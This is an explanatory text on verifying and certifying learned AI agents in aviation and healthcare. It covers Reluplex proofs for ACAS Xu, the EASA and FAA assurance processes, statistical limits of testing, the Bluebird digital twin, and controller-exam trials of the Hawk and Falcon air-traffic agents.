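ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns to the left or right. Its table needs more than two gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. It takes five numbers describing the other aircraft's distance and direction and both aircraft's speeds. It then scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn.

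Developers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every value of five continuous inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the networks for whole ranges of inputs.

Each network contains 300 units that leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit has two cases, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations, far too many to check one at a time. Reluplex writes the network as a set of equations and inequalities, adds the negation of the property, and searches for an input that satisfies all of them. Any such input is a counterexample, and if Reluplex can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

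To save time, Reluplex lets units temporarily break their own rule and corrects them as it goes. It considers a unit's two cases separately only after several corrections have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the units in this way was often enough to settle the rest. Even so, some properties took days:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" gets a good enough score | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time | 110 hours |
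| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | The one network tested ran out of time | – |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

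The last result confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also shown. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow, failed for 35 networks. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. As with the Rules of the Air, a failed check could mean that either the agent or the property was wrong.

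Katz and colleagues also warn that their results are not strictly guaranteed, because the computer's arithmetic introduces rounding errors. A larger limitation is that each proof covers a single decision. An aircraft receives a long series of decisions, which can lead to a collision even if each one satisfies its property. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked the networks together with the aircraft's motion, working backwards from collisions, and found that the combined system was unsafe.

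### How learning can undo a proof

Katz and colleagues expected the developers to correct the faulty network by retraining it. Retraining can change numbers throughout a network, so properties proved for the old version may be false for the new one. Learning can cause the same problem in a much simpler agent. If the taxiing agent learns that waiting for a new clearance wastes time, and adds a step that takes it from "stopped, no clearance" straight to taxiing, the old proof no longer applies.

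Some changes are harmless, however. If the agent learns never to set off again once it has stopped, it has fewer possible steps than before, and removing steps cannot make the forbidden combination reachable. Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, took up Weld and Etzioni's question of how to keep agents from doing harm and worked out which changes are safe for agents whose plans have a finite number of states:

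- If the agent removes a step, or takes it under fewer conditions, every property that held before still holds.
- If it adds a step, or takes one under more conditions, engineers have to check again.
- If it replaces one step with another, the result depends on the kind of property. Some replacements preserve every property of the form "this never happens" but can break one of the form "this eventually happens".

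For example, the agent might learn to look for a runway with a shorter queue instead of stopping at the first one. If it keeps its clearance, it still never taxis without permission. But it could now taxi forever, so the property that every taxiing aircraft eventually stops no longer holds.

When a change to the plan does need checking, Gordon's methods re-examine only the parts it could affect. In her experiments, one method was up to half a billion times faster than checking everything again, which could make it practical to check an agent that adapts while in use.

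These rules do not apply to neural networks, because a round of training does not add or remove identifiable steps. Developers can stop the network from learning once it is in service and verify each new version before release. They can also prove something that does not depend on the network. For example, Jeannin and colleagues' proof is about which advice is safe. If developers change the ACAS X table, the proof remains valid and they only have to repeat the eight-day comparison.

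### Larger networks, several agents and plans from language models

Tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams ran their tools on 25 sets of problems, using hardware of equal cost. One set, introduced in 2022, uses VGG-16, an image-recognition network with about 138 million parameters. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to the kind of network common in image recognition.

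Engineers can usually prove only weaker properties of image networks than of ACAS Xu, typically that small changes to one particular picture do not change its label. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe "the other aircraft is directly ahead" with a few inequalities. Nobody can do that for "this picture contains an aircraft" or "this patient is describing a heart attack". For a triage agent, the lack of such a description is a more basic obstacle to proof than the size of the language model.

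An agent trained by reinforcement learning to control traffic signals falls between these cases. If its inputs are queue lengths and waiting times, engineers can use the same tools to prove, for example, that it always chooses to change the lights once someone has waited two minutes. Proving that queues never block a junction is harder because that depends on many decisions, on drivers and on neighbouring agents. Engineers can calculate which states the traffic could reach after each decision, but they usually have to overestimate the range of states, and the overestimate can grow with each decision until they can't use it to rule out a blocked junction.

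When a system has several agents, it helps to prove properties of each one separately and then combine the results, as Dennis and colleagues recommend. Suppose the road between two junctions has room for 40 cars. Engineers could prove that the agent at the second junction never reports more free space than there is, after allowing for cars already on the way, and that the agent at the first never sends more cars than the reported space can hold. Together, these properties ensure that the road cannot overfill, so engineers don't have to check every combination of the agents' behaviour. The argument fails if a message arrives late or cars enter from a side street that the model leaves out.

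Language models are too large and their inputs too varied for most such proofs, but developers can have a model write a plan and then check the plan. If a model wrote the first version of the taxiing agent, the checker would return the sequence of events in which the controller withdraws clearance, and the model could revise the plan until it passed. This works even if the model is unreliable, provided the developers check the right properties. For example, a plan that keeps the aircraft parked forever would pass a check that only forbids taxiing without clearance. If the model also translates the written rules into logic, a translation mistake could produce a valid proof of the wrong rule.

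### The model and the world

Critics of formal verification object that it proves facts about a model rather than a real aircraft. The ACAS X proof, for example, assumes that pilots follow the system's advice. At Überlingen, the Tu-154's crew did not follow the advice from their own system, so even a perfect proof of that kind would not have prevented the collision. Webster and colleagues accept the general point, writing that their conclusions are only as useful as their confidence in the model.

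Aviation's record strengthens the objection. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that accidents such as the MCAS crashes come from bad requirements, not from failures of verification. If they are right, better proofs improve verification, which is already the part of the process that works best.

However, that record comes from software whose behaviour engineers could specify and review. They cannot review a table with 648 billion points or a network's weights in the same way, and tests can easily miss rare errors. Suppose a system gives dangerous advice in one encounter in ten million. If testers simulate 1.5 million random encounters, they have an 86% chance of missing the problem. An exhaustive check finds it however rare it is, as long as the model includes it and the property being checked rules it out.

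Engineers can also use a proof to identify the assumptions they still need to check. For most ACAS X advice, the researchers' model assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds. Airlines can measure response times in simulators and from flight records. If one pilot in 200 takes longer, the proof does not cover those encounters, and the safety case needs other evidence for them.

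## Assuring the parts of an agent that are learned

Engineers can prove only a few properties of a neural network, so a safety case for a learned component needs a lot of other evidence. EASA calls the work of producing this evidence learning assurance. Developers have to find and correct errors in the learning process and show that the model performs well enough, including on inputs that were not in its training data.

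### Why tracing fails

Engineers cannot trace a requirement to a particular number in a neural network, because no single number implements it. They also lose coverage measurements. In conventional software, these help engineers find code that no requirement calls for, because when no test runs a branch, they ask why it is there.

The program that runs a neural network does much the same multiplications and additions for every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage of the code. Engineers would learn almost nothing from that test about how the network handles other inputs.

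Developers of a learned model link the requirements to the conditions of use (the operational domain), those conditions to the data, and the data to one version of the model and its test results. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA calls the operational domain a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can show that an output occurred in conditions for which they have evidence, but not which requirement led to it. This is weaker than tracing, because an engineer who finds a bad output cannot look up the line of code that caused it.

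### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. The first V of the W covers data and training, and the second covers turning the trained model into software on a real computer. The idea grew out of EASA's work in 2020 and 2021 with Daedalean, a company developing neural networks for aircraft.

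Suppose the heading agent contains a network that predicts how close two aircraft will come if one takes a proposed heading. Developers train it on radar records because real aircraft turn late and drift in the wind. Ordinary code then shows the heading only if the predicted distance is at least 7 nautical miles.

The developers first write requirements for the network itself, such as a limit on how often it may overestimate the distance and let a dangerous heading through. They also list the conditions in which it must meet those requirements, including the range of each variable and how often each value occurs, and link these conditions to the operational domain of the whole agent. This step produces reviewed requirements and a description of the conditions that is precise enough to compare with data.

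That description determines what data the developers need. Controllers rarely let aircraft get close, so two years of radar records may contain many routine crossings and hardly any near misses. The developers may therefore have to add simulated near misses. They check that the data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled, then divide them into one set for training, one for comparing candidate models and one kept back for the final test. The evidence from this step is the check results and a record of where the data came from and how the developers prepared them.

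Next, the developers train the network and record the data, settings and software behind each version, so that an investigator can find out how a faulty one came about. They must identify their training tools, but have to prove the tools reliable only if they use that reliability as evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA would rather developers relied on checks of the finished model. Training also produces a graph of performance over time. If the graph shows the network improving on the training data while getting worse on the comparison data, the network is memorising examples.

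The developers then verify the trained model on the test set they held back. They estimate its error rate, with a stated confidence, and identify the conditions in which it makes errors. They also check whether small changes to the input cause large changes in the output. If one aircraft's radar position shifts by a tenth of a mile, for example, the predicted distance should not drop from 8 miles to 5. Formal verification can help with such checks. In a joint project, EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace demonstrated it on a network that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings will last.

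The next step is implementation, usually on a smaller computer than the ones used for training. Engineers often make a network fit by storing its numbers less precisely. If the original network predicts 6.96 miles and the converted one gives 7.0, the agent will show a heading that it should have held back. The developers therefore document every conversion and compare outputs before and after it to show that it has not made the model worse. The program that runs the network is conventional software, so they can trace each calculation to the network's description under the usual standards and provide the ordinary software records as evidence.

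The developers then repeat the tests on the target hardware and measure how long each prediction takes. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that examining the software and hardware separately cannot confirm that the implemented model matches the trained one. The results apply only to that platform, so if the developers later change the processor, they have to work out which evidence to produce again.

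EASA's first concept paper, from 2021, places an independent check of the data and the learning process near the end of the assurance process. People who did not build the network might find that the test set overlaps with the training data. For example, one crossing of two aircraft appears in dozens of successive radar updates. If the developers divided the updates at random between the two sets, the network has been trained on part of nearly every crossing in the test set, and its score partly measures memorization. The check produces a report on whether the data match the domain and whether the test set was separate. Engineers then verify the whole agent against its original requirements.

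### What 38,000 test cases can show

Developers measure the error rate on a sample, so they need to know how far the true rate could be from it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit. If a fixed model has a true error rate *p*, and *n* independent test cases give a measured rate *p̂*, then for any margin ε:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To be within 1 percentage point with 99.9% confidence, the developers set ε to 0.01 and require the right-hand side to be no more than 0.001:

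n ≥ ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 38,005

If the model gets 380 of those cases wrong, its measured error rate is 1% and the developers can be confident that the true rate is below 2%. The formula doesn't depend on the network's size or design, so it is useful for models that nobody can inspect.

This method requires developers to fix the model before the test. If they measured errors on the training data instead, the limit would have to hold for every network that training could have produced. A small network with 10,000 numbers of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and the method would then need about 1.1 billion cases. A test set also loses some of its value each time developers look at the results, adjust the network and test it on the same cases again.

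The test cases must also be independent. If 38,000 radar updates came from only 380 crossings, and the updates from each crossing were nearly identical, the margin would be about 10 percentage points instead of 1.

Finally, the test cases must come from the conditions in which the agent will work. Suppose the landing-sequence agent is used at an airport where the wind nearly always favours landing in one direction. It gets 0.5% of sequences wrong when aircraft land in that direction and 8% wrong when they land in the other, which accounts for 2% of the test cases. Its overall error rate is 0.65%. In a month when aircraft land in the other direction 30% of the time, the rate rises to 2.75%, well outside the margin, although the agent has not changed. Hoeffding's inequality limits the effect of chance in sampling, and it does not apply when the agent faces a different mix of conditions. Developers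 who measured the error rate for each direction separately could recalculate the overall rate for the new mix, but only if they had realised that direction mattered.

A margin of 1 percentage point is also too wide to verify a target of one failure in a billion. Even if the model made no errors in 38,005 cases, its true error rate could be almost 1% under the inequality. A sharper formula for error-free tests gives an upper limit of about 6.9 ÷ *n* with the same confidence, or one error in 5,500 cases here. Verifying the heading agent's target of one dangerous proposal in 130,000 would take about 900,000 independent cases without an error, and verifying one in a billion would take 6.9 billion.

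### Complete data and robust models

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants for a numerical limit on how much worse a model could perform on new inputs, but does not settle how to calculate it. The agency therefore had outside researchers look for practical methods in the EU-funded Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project. According to EASA, MLEAP dealt with generalisation to new inputs, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. EASA used an updated version of the W-shaped process as the reference for this work.

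Data are complete if they cover every part of the domain, and representative if they contain each condition about as often as the agent will meet it. A data set can be one without being the other. If one crossing in 10,000 is a near miss, a representative set of 38,000 crossings will contain about four near misses, far too few to learn from. Developers can add near misses to the training data, but they then need a representative test set to estimate the overall error rate and a separate test for near misses.

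Engineers can check whether a dataset is complete by dividing each condition into ranges and looking for combinations without data. Six conditions with ten ranges each give a million combinations, and ten conditions give ten billion, more than any radar archive could fill. Some combinations never occur in practice, so someone who knows air traffic has to decide whether an empty one is harmless or a dangerous gap.

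Measuring performance in each part of the domain also takes many test cases. If the developers divided the domain into just 100 regions and wanted the 1-point margin to hold in all of them at once, they would need about 61,000 cases per region under Hoeffding's inequality, or 6.1 million in total.

Robustness results depend on which disturbances the engineers consider. A network might work well despite random errors in radar positions but fail when a misaligned antenna shifts every position the same way. Tests cover only the disturbances that engineers try. A proof can cover every disturbance up to a size they choose, but usually only around particular inputs.

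### Reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and less supervision

EASA's earlier concept papers concentrate on supervised learning, in which developers collect and label the data before training starts. An agent trained by reinforcement learning produces its own data as it acts. The situations it encounters change as its policy changes, and it may rarely encounter the ones where mistakes are most dangerous.

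EASA's proposed third issue, from June 2026, extends the guidance to these agents. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that developers would check the training scenarios as well as the data. For an agent that controls traffic signals, they would need to know whether the scenarios include broken detectors, ambulances and crowds leaving a football match. They would also need to compare the simulated drivers with real ones, since an agent can learn to depend on drivers who always leave a junction clear.

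The same issue covers symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. EASA treats it separately from conventional programs because its reasoning engine can reach conclusions that nobody wrote down. The evidence therefore has to show that the knowledge base is correct and complete. For example, a landing-sequence agent might have one rule giving priority to aircraft low on fuel and another giving priority to aircraft with a medical emergency. An expert could approve each rule without noticing that no rule covers the case where both kinds of aircraft arrive together. OASIS also used explicit plans, and a similar agent would count as symbolic AI or as a conventional program depending on how much its software infers for itself.

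The proposed issue describes two kinds of oversight at Level 3, where people largely stop supervising. A person can monitor remotely and step in after an alert, or a separate system can do the monitoring. Like a runtime monitor, that system needs its own source of information.

The blog also reports that EASA includes language models in the paper's scope. Developers could use an off-the-shelf model, but only within strict limits on how critical its function is and after carefully evaluating its performance. EASA does not think it can currently certify artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do any kind of task.

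EASA's first proposed regulations on AI, NPA 2025-07, cover less. It describes them as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that they set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt these standards to individual parts of aviation.

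### The FAA's roadmap and the Collins case

EASA wrote general guidance first and applies it to projects afterwards, while the FAA is learning from individual projects before it writes detailed rules. Under the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance*, as summarised by Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants should use existing procedures wherever these work and begin with functions that can do little harm. The FAA will initially approve only "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and not "learning" AI, which keeps changing. EASA's framework likewise rules out continuous learning for now, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

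One of the first projects was Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network instead of a slower conventional calculation. Collins chose it as a trial because the pilot makes the decision and a bad suggestion has only minor safety effects. The company described the network, its operational domain, its data and its training to the FAA, and provided its test results. The two then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA did not relax its requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

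Cofer works for Collins, so this account comes partly from the applicant. The developers could also compare the network's answers with those of the conventional calculation, which many other projects cannot do. ACAS Xu allows a similar comparison, since its table contains the intended advice. Werner and colleagues describe Safety Net, a hybrid design that uses neural networks to save memory while ensuring that the compressed data remain correct. Nobody has such a table for the heading agent, whose predictions depend on what pilots and the wind will do.

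### ARP6983/ED-324 and AMLAS

Aircraft makers sell worldwide and want to prepare their evidence only once. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee that is writing a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard also follows a W-shaped process and leaves the existing software and hardware standards unchanged.

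The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE gave June 2026 as the target for publication in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the first edition will cover only the lower assurance levels, C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the two highest.

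They also report that the FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants requirements and evidence about six characteristics of the model:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- what it does inside and outside its operational domain
- how large its errors are likely to be in use
- how much statistical confidence the developers have in its outputs
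- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The FAA has a point, because developers could follow every step of a good process and still produce a network that fails when the wind changes. But measurements of the finished model can mislead too, so assurance needs evidence about both the process and the model. A network tested on crossings it has already seen will score well, and only someone who examines the history of the data will learn why.

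Researchers at the University of York took a third approach in 2021 with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which organises the work around a safety case. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers present their evidence and write down why it is good enough. The committee behind ARP6983/ED-324 drew on AMLAS, and others have extended it to reinforcement learning.

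Developers also use AMLAS in health care. Suppose a hospital wants a model that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. The hazard is that staff respond too late, so the developers might require the model to flag 95% of such patients at least two hours before they need intensive care. They train it on old records, using doctors' notes of deterioration as the labels. If the doctors missed some of these patients, the model will learn to miss similar ones, and a test on the same records will count these misses as correct. Checking that the labels match the doctors' notes would not reveal the problem. Developers who have to argue that the labels represent real deterioration are more likely to notice it.

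AMLAS sets no numerical targets of its own. Developers decide what evidence is enough, so reviewers may accept a weak argument if they lack the expertise to challenge it.

### Language models that someone else trained

All these methods work best when the developers control the data. A company that builds a triage agent on a commercial language model usually doesn't know what text the supplier used for training, so it cannot look for gaps in that text, reproduce the training or ask an independent team to check the text or the training. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the company does not control the hardware or the version. Downloading a model and running it locally gives the company that control, but it still cannot recover the training data from the weights.

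The company could train the model further on its own documented examples. Learning assurance would apply to those examples as usual, but much of the agent's behaviour would still come from the supplier's data.

The company can still test the model, because using Hoeffding's inequality does not require knowing how the supplier trained it. The company needs new cases, since the training text may contain published exam questions and their answers. It could collect real messages from patients and have three physicians judge each one. If each judgement took three minutes, 38,005 cases would take 5,700 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one physician. The result would apply only to the version tested and to patients who write similar messages.

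For now, the approach suits language models mainly where their mistakes do little harm or something else catches them. EASA reasons similarly about the AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification (aviation's term for formal evidence that a tool is reliable). On this reasoning, a language model that writes plans for the taxiing agent might be acceptable, provided the model checker tests every property that matters for safety. The triage agent would not be, because a patient who asks whether chest pain needs an ambulance cannot independently verify the answer.

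## Testing agents in simulation, examinations and live trials

A hospital that wants to know whether a triage agent is safe will probably test it on many cases and count the mistakes. If the agent makes none, the hospital still has to work out how much that proves. Part of this is arithmetic that depends only on the number of cases. It is harder to determine whether the agent will behave the same way with real patients as it did in the test.

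### What a clean test record proves

If an agent fails each case with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, it has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure. Testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After *n* test cases without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

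| Target failure rate | Clean testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases |
| 1 in 10,000 cases | 30,000 cases |
| 1 in 130,000 proposals (the heading agent) | 390,000 proposals |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

A busy clinic might collect 3,000 cases in a few months, but a fleet of 5,000 aircraft would need 200 years to fly 3 billion hours.

An agent that only just meets its target will nearly always fail such a test. Even an agent ten times better than a target of one mistake in 10,000 cases has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 30,000 cases. If it makes exactly one mistake, the testers need about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000 to support the same claim.

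The developers will usually want to fix the fault as well, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a worse fault. They see no way to rule this out by testing except to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure, so much of the earlier evidence no longer counts.

### Why testing alone can't support the highest targets

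Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, examined the ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and concluded that none of them works. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

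Testers can fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the trend in the failure rate, but reaching the required rate this way can take impractically long. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. Testers find the easy bugs first, and the later ones cause failures so rarely that most of the testing time yields no new information. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

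Another shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. As with backup agents, the benefit depends on how often the versions fail together. Butler and Finelli explain that measuring this takes as much testing as the developers were trying to avoid. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

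Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different route. They argue that someone with no prior opinion of a program, after watching it run for some time without a failure, should give it an even chance of running for the same time again without one. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify even odds on the next thousand, and confidence in a billion hours would require strong evidence from elsewhere. A good record with earlier products doesn't provide that evidence, because even after a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same reasoning leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short.

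They don't conclude that the targets are meaningless. A rate of one failure in a billion hours gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, which seems a reasonable requirement. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top integrity level but also acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

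The argument is weaker for systems that make decisions slowly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program receiving ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one receiving a single input a day needs only 1.32 years, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They had flight controls in mind and set the slow case aside, but many agents resemble the slow case. Suppose the heading agent makes 40 proposals an hour in a sector containing 20 aircraft. A simulator running 50 times faster than real time would produce 390,000 proposals in about eight days.

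That calculation omits the time a person or program needs to judge whether each of the 390,000 proposals was safe. Butler and Finelli note that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. The result is also based on simulated traffic, so its value depends on how good the simulator is.

### A digital twin of London's airspace

Project Bluebird has built one of the most detailed simulators of this kind. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the UK. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator as a "digital twin", a simulation that takes its data from the real system it copies. It copies the London Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over England and Wales. The twin draws on records of more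 than 20 million flights since 2016 and can also take a live feed.

A researcher chooses one or more of the centre's 32 sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths, but when one enters a chosen sector, the simulator moves it according to the agent's instructions. The agent can use most of the instructions that controllers use, including headings, heights and speeds. A simple software pilot carries them out after a realistic delay, and researchers can set it to misinterpret them. The agent receives a wind forecast but not the "true" wind in which the aircraft fly.

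The twin also varies how aircraft perform, because an agent trained with aircraft that always fly the same way may learn their exact paths and do badly with real ones. Two Boeing 737s given the same instruction can descend quite differently, depending on their weight, the weather and the airline's procedures. Pepper and colleagues compared the twin's most likely predictions with a week of real descents by one type of 737. The predicted rate of descent was wrong by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA, the standard industry model.

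That is a big improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would put the aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which is more than the 1,000 feet of vertical separation controllers need. An agent therefore can't rely on a single predicted path, however good the model. The twin generates a range of plausible paths so that testers can see whether the agent leaves enough room.

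Many researchers use far simpler tests. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), an agent guides an aircraft across a grid to a target without entering a single no-fly zone. Its route in a sample episode is smooth and safe. The test is a reasonable way to study how the agent makes decisions, which was the purpose of the work, but it provides almost no evidence of how the agent would perform in a sector with twenty aircraft.

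### The controllers' examination

Bluebird's researchers have developed five mature agents with the twin, including one trained by reinforcement learning. They have tested two of the others on a version of the examination that NATS gives its trainee controllers. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues adapted the examination from a five-month basic course that follows the UK regulator's requirements (*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026). Agents can practise on about 30 exercises. The examination then consists of three 30-minute exercises that they haven't encountered before.

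Instructors watch each run and write a report, grading each area of competence on a four-point scale. A separate assessor reads the reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each area. The agent must be satisfactory in every area to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and the assessor will usually forgive a small isolated error but not a pattern of them.

The two agents were Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers, and Falcon, which searches for the most efficient set of safe routes:

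| Agent and date | Safety | Planning | Controlling | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In January, Hawk let three aircraft leave the sector at the wrong height. Its developers changed its rules so that it dealt with exit heights and moved aircraft into position earlier, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed height. Falcon did well on coordination from the start because its designers had made the exit conditions a constraint on its search. But its routes were less orderly than the ones instructors teach.

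Neither agent let two aircraft get too close. They failed on safety because NATS teaches controllers to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. For example, a controller might predict that a climbing aircraft will pass 6 miles behind another. If the pilot climbs slowly or the wind changes, the gap could be only 4 miles. A controller who first stops the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft doesn't depend on the prediction. The assessors found six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation. They also found one unsafe instruction, which Hawk made safe only afterwards by adding headings.

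Both agents would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only losses of separation, but that score would have meant little. Three 30-minute exercises total 90 minutes, so by the rule of three, a clean record is compatible with as many as two losses of separation per hour. The instructors learned much more from the same 90 minutes because they were judging the agents' technique. However, judging technique works only if good technique in a few situations is a sign of good technique in others.

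The results also depend on the instructors' judgement. Carvell and colleagues measured how consistent that judgement was by having at least seven instructors grade each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is well above chance, and they were as consistent about agents as about people. This level of agreement is good enough to identify a weak candidate, but one instructor's grade could easily differ from another's.

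The researchers left out parts of the job so that software could take the examination. The agents sent their instructions as computer commands, so nobody tested whether they could talk to pilots by radio. Agreements with neighbouring sectors were already in place, and the researchers could switch off the wind. The sector, Medway, is fictional. The examination also omitted the "human factors" grade, which covers qualities such as resilience after a mistake, because nobody has yet worked out what it should mean for a machine. A person who passes the basic course is still a long way from controlling real traffic.

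Kent and colleagues say that Agent Mallard, which chooses among predefined lanes and heights, will face the same examination. NATS also used its BLADE platform, which grew out of Bluebird, to help assess human applicants for controller training in autumn 2025 (NATS (2026)).

The next step is shadow operation, in which the agent receives live data but nobody acts on its output. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, told IBTimes UK that the project aimed to run such trials by the end of 2026. They would test the agents on traffic that nobody had selected or cleaned up, but they wouldn't show what happens when the agent is in charge. If the agent chooses to turn an aircraft left but the real controller turns it right, the agent then has to deal with a situation it would not have created. The researchers can simulate the left turn in the twin instead, but then the controllers in neighbouring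 sectors are no longer reacting to what the agent does.

### The FDA's competency approach

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper applies a similar idea to generative AI in medicine. The FDA describes its approach as "inspired at a high level" by how physicians train and qualify. Developers would first test the device on benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirm the results in clinical conditions.

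One of the benchmark stage's ten elements deals specifically with agents. Innolitics explains that developers would run large numbers of automated tests on the configuration they intend to sell. A language model's behaviour depends on its instructions and on the tools and documents connected to it, so a company that tests the model alone and then adds a tool for ordering drugs has not tested the product.

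DHInsights compares this stage to a board exam, the test that US doctors take to qualify in a specialty. It lists five dimensions of competence: clinical knowledge, analytic capabilities, safety behaviours, communication and generalizability. A triage agent, for example, would have to recognise an emergency and pass it to a person, and do so equally well for different groups of patients. Independent adjudicators might run the exam so that companies don't assess their own agents.

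For the second stage, the paper describes five kinds of clinical confirmation. They range from tests on retrospective data, which are records of patients already treated, to a prospective study, in which researchers enrol patients and then follow what happens to them. According to MedTech Dive, the second stage would test the final version that users see.

Developers of a triage agent could start with old records, which are cheap and put nobody at risk. They could run thousands of cases in a day and compare the agent's advice with what turned out to be wrong with each patient. But the records contain only the answers to questions that staff asked at the time. If the agent's next question is whether a chest pain spreads to the left arm, and the nurse never asked, the records can't supply the answer. They may also lack the most important outcomes, such as those of patients who went home and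 later fell ill somewhere else.

Shadow operation would show whether the agent can cope with missing data, slow computers and the current mix of patients, but not whether patients follow its advice, because they never receive it. To find that out, the developers could let the agent advise patients while a nurse checks every answer. If the nurse corrects one answer in 50, the developers learn how often the nurse disagrees with the agent, but not how many of the uncorrected answers were wrong.

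Only a prospective study with a comparison group can show whether patients do better with the agent than without it. Even then, a difference in rare harms is hard to detect. If one patient in 1,000 is seriously harmed under normal triage and the agent halves that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

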